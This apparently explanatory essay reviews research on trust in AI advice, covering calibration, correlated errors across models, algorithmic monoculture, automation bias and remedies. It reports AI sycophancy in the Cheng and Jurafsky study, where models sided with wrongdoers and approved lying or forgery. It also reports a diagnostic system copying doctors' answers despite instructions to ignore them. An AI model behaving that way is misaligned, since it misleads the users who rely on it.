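Fregosi and colleagues call the advice on the first eight puzzles "calibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers, not of each one. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence will get about 10 of them wrong, and those errors will mislead people. So the difference between 20 points and 2 shows how much people rely on the label, but overstates how much a calibrated system would help.

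An older experiment varied the whole system's calibration. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged which city a photograph showed, with help from a system that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated version, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

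Only 26% of the people with the overconfident version noticed that its confidence was too high, and only 29% of those with the underconfident version noticed that it was too low. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the problem and gave them feedback. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also lost trust in the system's answers and rejected more good advice. They could have ignored the percentages and kept using a system that was right 70% of the time, but that is hard once the percentages have made it look unreliable.

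### Friendly answers and good explanations

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. The participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set and got a false answer, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the assistant more credible when it replied more conversationally.

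All the answers in this experiment were false, so it can't show whether a friendly style also makes people believe true answers more. It probably does, because the style has nothing to do with what the answers say about ginger or chemotherapy. If so, friendliness makes people more confident without making them better at telling true answers from false ones.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was required for some and optional for the rest. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the option used it, but they may have been suspicious already, so the optional button may not have caused all of their scepticism. Even so, the button gave people evidence about the specific answer,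 while the icon only reminded them that AI systems make mistakes in general.

An explanation can also provide that kind of evidence if the reader can check it. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong may change her mind when a chatbot adds up the two prices. She doesn't have to trust the chatbot, because she can check the sum. Goldman calls this *direct* justification, as opposed to treating someone's skill at arguing as a sign that they know the subject.

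Most medical explanations aren't like this for a patient. If a chatbot tells the woman that her headache is harmless because tension in the neck muscles can cause pain in the head, she may find the explanation plausible without knowing whether it fits her case. In earlier research by Gagan Bansal and others, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right (cited by Fregosi and colleagues, and by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*). Fregosi and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which misleading explanations led people to reject correct advice.

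### Answers that agree with the user

People also tend to trust a source that agrees with them. This is reasonable if the source reached its conclusion independently, as in the earlier table, but much less so if the source is an AI system that shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also approved of 47% of a separate set of harmful acts, including forging signatures and lying. In one Reddit post, a visitor to a park with no bins had hung rubbish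 on a tree. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up.

A forum's verdict on a quarrel isn't objectively correct, and the forum's members read only one side's account. But the models were given the same account, so its one-sidedness doesn't explain why they were so much more lenient.

In the same study, more than 2,400 people read or had conversations with sycophantic and less sycophantic models. A 2025 version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that people had more confidence in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity, and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system didn't change its effects. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) adds that people found it hard to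 tell when a model was being too agreeable.

A sycophantic system's disapproval is stronger evidence than its approval. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user 90% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, about as much as the word of a source that is right 64% of the time, while its disagreement multiplies the odds that she is wrong by 0.5/0.1, or 5. So if she tells the chatbot that her headache is probably nothing and it agrees, she has learnt very little, but if it tells her to go to hospital, she should take that more seriously.

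People may not choose the chatbot that would give them this information. Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot supported their view enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer replies and felt that they had learnt more. An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the supportive one. (Feeling that one has learnt more isn't the same as having learnt more, which the experiment apparently didn't test.)

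Park and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer to consult an adviser who recommends against the conclusion they would favour. They asked 121 people about their values, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended what the person's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values, the second recommended the same thing for other reasons, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. People most often wanted to ask the third adviser, which got 40% of the choices.

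This preference seems encouraging, because an adviser who shares a person's aims but not her conclusion may show her something she has missed. However, the experiment can't show whether people chose the better adviser, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answers. Park and colleagues also used a questionnaire to infer which option people's values favoured. Some people may really have preferred the other option, in which case the adviser was agreeing with them. The preference for that adviser weakened when people chose whom to use for a new task. People chose no adviser 12% of the time for a consultation and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

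### Declining to answer

A source that sometimes says it doesn't know is more trustworthy when it does answer only if the questions it declines are ones it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a system would get 80 of 100 questions right. If it declines 20, and 15 of those would have been wrong, it is right on 75 of the 80 it answers, or about 94%. If it declines 20 at random, it will still be right about 80% of the time.

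Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI system that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. One group got advice on every decision. The other group learnt that the system would give advice only when this was likely to help, and the system withheld advice on two decisions.

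The researchers compared how often people switched to the system's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice. Self-rated financial experts switched 53.3% of the time with the selective system and 38.2% of the time with the one that always gave advice. Everyone else switched 68.1% and 73.4% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts who used the selective system also reported less mental effort, and Wolczynski and colleagues think these people were more open to advice because they had less of it to deal with.

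But the system had withheld its advice at random, so the withholding was no evidence of its reliability. The self-rated experts still became more willing to follow its advice. This did no harm in the experiment, and may have helped them, because the advice was sound in both groups. A developer could get the same effect with a bad system by making it decline a few questions and telling users that it is selective.

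Real systems also decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. On the *ConfidenceBench* questions about the exact wording of books, most refusals were about copyright. A system may also fail to decline when it should. If a wrong answer loses five times as many points as a right one earns, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 5/6, or about 83%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models didn't decline as they should have, although their stated confidence remained as informative as before. So a user who sees a low confidence figure next to an answer may have to decide for herself not to rely on it.

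### Asking a source about itself

The woman could ask the chatbot whether its medical advice is reliable. Reid thought it ridiculous to ask a man whether he is honest. A source may sometimes give evidence about itself, but if she doesn't trust the chatbot enough to take its word about headaches, she has no reason to trust it more about its own accuracy. The lawyers in New York made this mistake when they relied on ChatGPT to confirm a case it had invented.

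What a chatbot says about its own reliability is evidence only if good and poor chatbots differ in how often they say it. Suppose 95% of good chatbots and 90% of poor ones would say "yes" when asked whether their medical advice is reliable. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that a chatbot is good by only 1.06, while a "no" halves them. A standard warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't change the odds if every chatbot shows it under every answer.

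A stated confidence of 90% is also a system's report about itself. It can be informative because people such as ffrench-Constant and colleagues have checked such figures against the correct answers, but that evidence may not apply to a model they didn't test.

### Track records on the right kind of question

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't answer a question herself can still check an expert's answer later, if the question has become easy by then. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there can find out by looking at the sky. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that this person knows something, even if she doesn't understand any astronomy.

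Some philosophers object that novices lack the expertise needed to use criteria like Goldman's properly. A novice may not know, for instance, which degrees matter or which experts have copied from others. The objection is strong against relying on arguments and credentials but weaker against relying on track records, at least where everyone can eventually see the results. A patient can learn from a scan whether the doctor's diagnosis was right, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists.

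A good record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of reliability on another. Nearly all the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did well on multi-step calculations. Flash-Lite did badly even on these, and was severely overconfident about physical puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books. The volunteer's accuracy also varied, from 92% on the physical puzzles and 88% on the mathematics to 56% on the wording of books.

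An overall test score depends partly on the mix of questions in the test. If a system is right on 95% of calculations and 55% of questions about exact wording, it scores 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. On a test with nine calculations for every question about wording, the same system scores 91%. Someone who wants to check a quotation should expect the system to be right 55% of the time, whichever score the developer reports.

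Even a test on the right subject may contain few questions of the right kind. The alarming figure for ChatGPT Health came from only four cases. That would also be too few for a perfect score to be reassuring, because a chatbot that gets 80% of such emergencies right would get all four right 41% of the time.

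## What is risked by relying on one system

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles further east, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The Royal Majesty found its position by GPS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot didn't detect the change, so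 it steered by the estimates while wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off course. Nobody noticed for more than 34 hours (Lee and See's review gives 24).

The crew had other evidence of the ship's position. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers twice that evening and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer did nothing. When he didn't see a buoy he expected, he told the captain that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

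This looks like automation bias, but the ship's routine checks also failed, because they depended on the same information. Every hour, the officers marked the ship's position on a chart using coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm was set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading readings, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship drifted.

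Relying on one system carries two separate risks. People and checks that seem independent of the system may share its errors, and its users may lose the ability to notice those errors.

### When agreement counts

In the earlier example, two doctors who are each right 80% of the time can outweigh a specialist who is right 90% of the time only if their errors are independent. If one of the two copies the other, the probability that they are right drops to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9), and the woman should believe the specialist.

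The doctors' answers look the same in both cases. If she always sided with the majority of the three, she would be right 92.8% of the time with independent doctors, but only 80% of the time if one of the two copied the other. In the second case, she would do better by asking the specialist alone.

Most real sources fall somewhere between independence and copying. Statisticians measure this with the correlation of their errors, r, which is 0 if one source's errors say nothing about the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. If n sources have an average correlation of r, their *effective number* is

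n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effect of correlation between sources on their average score. Each of n sources scores 1 when it is right, which happens with probability p, and 0 when it is wrong. If the sources are independent, the variance of their average score (a measure of how much it fluctuates) is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows. If each pair of sources has correlation r, every pair adds a further amount, and the variance becomes p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources.

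For five systems with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

| Number of systems | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The upper limit is 1/r, however many systems a person consults. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly reports that if every pair of models is equally correlated, adding more models doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of error to zero.

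The effective number measures how much the sources repeat one another, not their accuracy. Five independent sources that are each right 55% of the time have an effective number of 5, but a person may still do better with one source that is right 90% of the time.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Chatbots from rival companies are less independent than people might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

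Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. But the result is a reason not to ask one chatbot to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. The last four models added only 0.22 of a vote.

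A 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet explains why people expect more from a panel. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

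In this test, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But models also share errors on exam-style questions with one right answer, such as those Kim and colleagues used, and those errors are harder to explain this way.

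*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. But the calculation appears to use how often the models' answers matched, which would make 1.6 too low, because models' answers also match when they are all correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. At face value, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. However, Spiro defines an error as the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. If an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction,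 even if each worked alone. The 0.77 therefore includes unavoidable bad luck, and the human figures may come from questions where luck mattered less.

These studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't give one correlation that applies to every pair of chatbots. Still, they make it unreasonable to count three chatbots as three independent sources. The woman with the headache would learn something if a second chatbot agreed with the first, but probably much less than if the doctor did.

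### When everyone uses the same system

Suppose ten hospitals use separate systems to read scans, each right 90% of the time. If the systems' errors are independent, a patient who goes to two hospitals gets a wrong reading from both only 1% of the time. If all ten hospitals use the same system, she gets two wrong readings 10% of the time. Each hospital is as accurate as before, but the second hospital's agreement is no longer evidence that the first reading was right.

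Researchers call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting one variety of a crop everywhere, which leaves every field open to the same disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the problem mathematically in 2021. Summarising that work and later research, Kim and colleagues write that employers who all screen applicants with the same algorithm can end up worse off, and that an applicant it rejects may be shut out of every job.

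Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job description, 75% would have got none.

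Random ranking spreads rejections more evenly than good employers would, because some applicants don't suit the job and each employer would independently turn them down. So the 20% isn't a measure of unfair rejection. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg also argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those the algorithm favours can choose the offer they like best from several. But the people it wrongly rejects have nowhere else to apply.

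Shared errors could also spread from AI systems to people. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, which explained the change. Any extra influence of the models was too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason not to copy them.

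### A quiz with two AI advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams, each with two AI advisers. On the questions that tested how they took advice, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both advisers' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose a final one. Developers had built the 16 advisers from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two advisers could share underlying models.

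The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an adviser picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. This is much better than people did in most of the earlier experiments, but these players knew a lot about quizzes, wanted to win, and had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice.

Teams missed correct advice more often than they were misled by wrong advice. When a team's first answer was wrong and an adviser had the right one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When the first answer was right, the team switched to an adviser's wrong answer 1.7% of the time.

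Having two advisers made it more likely that at least one was right, which happened on 77.6% of the questions. If the advisers had been equally accurate and made their errors independently, this would have been 83.5%. The difference implies an error correlation of roughly 0.25, which makes the two advisers equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But every team had two advisers, so the study can't show how much the second adviser improved a team's results.

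The second adviser sometimes did harm. In 31 cases, one adviser agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Thirty-one cases are too few for an exact rate, but the gap from 3.9% is very large. An adviser that repeats a person's mistake can make her feel that two sources support it, and lead her to reject the adviser that could correct her.

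Agreement between the two advisers may be less reliable than the study suggests. When teams changed their answer to one that both advisers gave, they were right 100% of the time, but Gor and colleagues excluded cases in which the team and both advisers were all wrong. When both advisers shared a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time according to the paper's text, but 0% of the time according to a table.

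### Losing the ability to check

The officers of the Royal Majesty probably still knew how to navigate, but they had stopped using the skill. The captain had been at sea for 32 years, and none of them had worked on such a heavily automated bridge before. The watch officers knew what the two abbreviations on the GPS screen meant. But the equipment had changed their job from finding the ship's position to watching a display that was nearly always right. The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, they may have thought it unnecessary to use two independent sources.

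Rebuilding a lost skill takes practice, so it is slower than restoring a neglected habit with a firm rule. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who leave their thinking to AI systems may lose both the ability and the motivation to solve problems alone. As people get worse at a task, they also get worse at judging how far to trust the system that does it for them, so they may rely on it even more. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that doctors' diagnostic skills could deteriorate while hospitals reorganise their work around AI and leave fewer people to oversee it.

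This is plausible, but their paper argues that researchers should measure over-reliance and doesn't itself measure how fast anyone loses a skill. The closest evidence they cite comes from randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and more similar phrases, even after they stopped using it. But a writer can become less original without becoming worse at spotting false statements.

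The quiz gives some evidence that working with AI systems can also teach people something about when to believe each one. When their advisers disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first but 75.0% later on. However, the sessions lasted only about two hours, and the players practised their own skill on every question. Someone who asks a chatbot first and never attempts an answer gets no such practice, and may not learn where the chatbot goes wrong either.

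A loss of skill matters less if the system improves in the meantime. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and a doctor catches 40 of them, so 10 get through. If she later catches only 40% of its errors, 30 get through. But if the system has also improved and makes only 15 errors, she catches 6 and 9 get through. Patients are slightly safer than before, although she has lost half her ability to catch errors.

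They are safer only while the system keeps working that well. If an update brings back the old error rate, 30 errors get through, and the doctor is now less likely to notice that anything has changed. A person who forgets how to do long division risks little, since another calculator is always at hand, but a doctor is often the backup for the system that now does the work she used to practise on. Somebody also has to supply the correct answers for testing the next version. If all doctors learnt to read scans by agreeing with the same system, their answers would no longer be an independent test of it.

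The loss may be hardest to notice where nobody can easily check the result. Ibrahim and colleagues also worry about people who consult chatbots on relationships, careers and ethical choices. A doctor who misses a disease may find out later, but someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a job won't find out how the other choice would have gone, so neither her judgement nor the chatbot's gets corrected.

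### When one source is enough

For most questions, using several sources isn't worth the time. If a source is right 99% of the time and a mistake would cost £20, the average loss from trusting it is 20p a question, so even a perfect check would be worth no more than 20p. If the source is right 90% of the time and a mistake would cost £2,000, the average loss is £200, so a phone call to someone else is well worth the time.

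Adding a second or third source can also reduce accuracy if the new source is weaker and gets an equal vote. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, even if all three are independent. The same happened to Kohli's panel on a second set of sentence pairs, where the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority of the nine only 77.7%. The gap between strong and weak models can be wide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

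Someone who weighed the three sources correctly would avoid this loss. The two weaker sources together multiply the odds by about 5.4 and the best one by 9, so she would always follow the best one and be right 90% of the time. The other two would not make her more accurate, but she would know to be less sure when they disagreed.

A person can follow the best source only if they know which one it is. On the main task in Kohli's study, the average model was right about 67.5% of the time, the panel 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. The panel would have been more accurate than a model picked at random, but someone who had tested the models first could have got nearly the same accuracy from the best one without running the other eight.

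One source is enough when people have tested it on the kind of question at hand, and when a mistake would do little harm or would soon become obvious. It is also enough when the only other sources are copies of it. A second source is much more useful if the first could be wrong without anyone noticing and the mistake would do serious harm, provided the second gets its information in a different way.

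Whether one source is enough depends on how much error is safe at the time. In the open ocean, the Royal Majesty could be several miles off course without danger, so its officers could safely rely on GPS for hours at a time. They needed a second source as they approached the shoals. Near the American coast, they expected the two receivers to agree to within about 500 metres, so one careful comparison that evening would have exposed the error.

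## What brings trust closer to reliability

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from following an AI system's mistakes. Some make people more suspicious of all its advice, so they also reject more right answers. Others help people tell which answers are wrong.

One way to test whether people can tell right advice from wrong is to add the share of right advice they follow to the share of wrong advice they reject. Only a total above 100% suggests that they can. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the total was 111.6% for people who saw only the overall advice and 112.8% for those who also saw all the extra information, so the extra information hardly improved their judgement.

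### Making people answer first

One remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Cognitive forcing functions* are measures that interrupt a quick decision, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that doctors use. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system chose the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

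In the simple versions, people saw the system's suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing versions, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| | No AI | Simple versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
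| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the system was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple versions and 67% with forcing. Adding the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected gives about 108% for the simple versions and 119% for forcing, so forcing probably did make people somewhat better at judging the advice. But the system was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right advice nearly cancelled the larger gain on wrong advice.

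The three forcing versions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. People also found them more complex to use.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *Beyond Awareness* (2025), Cau and Spano had 159 people predict incomes. Those who answered first and then saw an AI system's prediction were more accurate than those without AI, but Cau and Spano attribute the gain to excessive agreement with the system, not to careful judgement of its advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

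### Warnings, hints and sources

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other measures. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered, saw right or wrong advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other three groups each got one measure: a warning to verify the advice, highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or hints that left them to work out the answer.

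The measures reduced over-reliance, but they generally also led people to reject more good advice. Only the warning made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions, possibly because people can reread a logic question to check the advice but can't count beans that are hidden from view. There were only two logic questions, so the result may not hold for other logic questions. The hints helped people keep their own right answers, but people took much longer to work through them.

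Advice is easier to judge when checking it takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which sources, unlike explanations, helped people accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. But sources can help in this way only if people open them.

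### Coloured signals for doctors

A warning that is the same for every answer can't show people which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one that changed from case to case. Seventy-two doctors, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green signal for each case.

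According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice, and to choose the signal's colour from the average rating. The signal would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% would average 80% and produce a red signal.

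Doctors who saw both the colour signals and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The accuracy figure could change only their general level of trust, while the colours could help them tell the cases apart. Because the doctors saw both together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

The improvement could also come from general suspicion, because half the advice was wrong. Suppose the signals and the figure only made doctors more suspicious, raising their scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowering them by 5 points on cases with correct advice. Their average would rise by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. If only 10% of the advice were wrong, the same suspicion would lower their average by 2.5 points.

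The colours may also work less well on mistakes that a model makes by itself. The three models had no particular tendency to make the errors that the researchers planted. But models often share mistakes, and GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so all three might be confident in a wrong answer that each would have given.

### Who should go first, the doctor or the system

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for 70 US doctors to work with a version of GPT-4. The model was already an older one when the trial took place in late 2024 and early 2025. For 27 of the doctors, the system analysed each written case first. The other 43 gave their own answers before seeing its analysis. The system could then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

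Doctors averaged 85% when the system went first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who answered first had averaged 75% before seeing the system's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the system went first. Answering first therefore didn't protect them from worse decisions, at least with a system that averaged 87% by itself.

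Since the researchers planted no errors, the trial doesn't test whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. Much of the improvement may have come from following a system that was usually right. Among the doctors who answered before seeing the analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, access to GPT-4 hardly helped. Everett, Bunning and colleagues credit the improvement to the way their system worked with doctors. That may be right, but their doctors also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

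Answering first also caused a new problem, because the system tended to copy the doctors even though the researchers had told it to ignore their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, but only 3% if it hadn't. People who want an independent second opinion are therefore better off writing down their own answer but not showing it to the system until it has answered.

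### Learning from outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments underestimate how well people could use AI, because participants get little chance to learn. They reanalysed the research in Vaccaro's meta-analysis, which they count as 74 studies. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that got this feedback.

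Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI system to either the people or the system alone, whichever did better. The figures below show the difference, measured in standard deviations. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI system explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

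Feedback was associated with an improvement of about 0.6 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94) in the studies with explanations, but made no clear difference in those without.

Someone who always follows whichever of the two is better overall would score zero on this measure. People can therefore get from −0.31 to zero just by learning that the system is usually better than they are. To get above zero, they need to know when to follow it. The evidence that feedback teaches this is weaker, because plausible values for the 0.30 run from −0.18 to 0.48.

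None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have had other advantages. Berger and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies one at a time, and the studies with feedback still did better each time. But they accept that only experiments can settle whether feedback itself made the difference.

Jones and colleagues varied feedback in an experiment, and people learnt to favour the accurate adviser only when they received feedback. A good track record didn't clearly raise trust more in a chatbot that discussed the question than in one that only named an answer. People may therefore have been learning how often the adviser was right rather than how to recognise a bad argument.

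### What developers and the law ask for

In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic, the company that makes them, says it wants Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. But it accepts some reliance. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also accepts that people can reasonably depend on an AI system for information, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust would change if it weren't.

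In its Model Spec, the equivalent document, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when they have it and not to flatter users, steer them towards an agenda, or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. These rules could help with some causes of misplaced trust, but they describe how the companies want their models to behave. Users still need tests to find out what a particular model does.

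Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, which include some that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in Qazi's first trial missed errors despite 20 hours of training. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

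These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### A procedure for deciding how far to rely on a source

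Someone who often asks a source similar questions can do the following:

1. Define the kind of question narrowly. "Travel" is too broad if the source is good at train times and bad at visas.
2. Check a sample of its answers to that kind of question and count the errors.
3. For each new question, write down your own answer first if you have some skill in the subject, and don't show it to the source.
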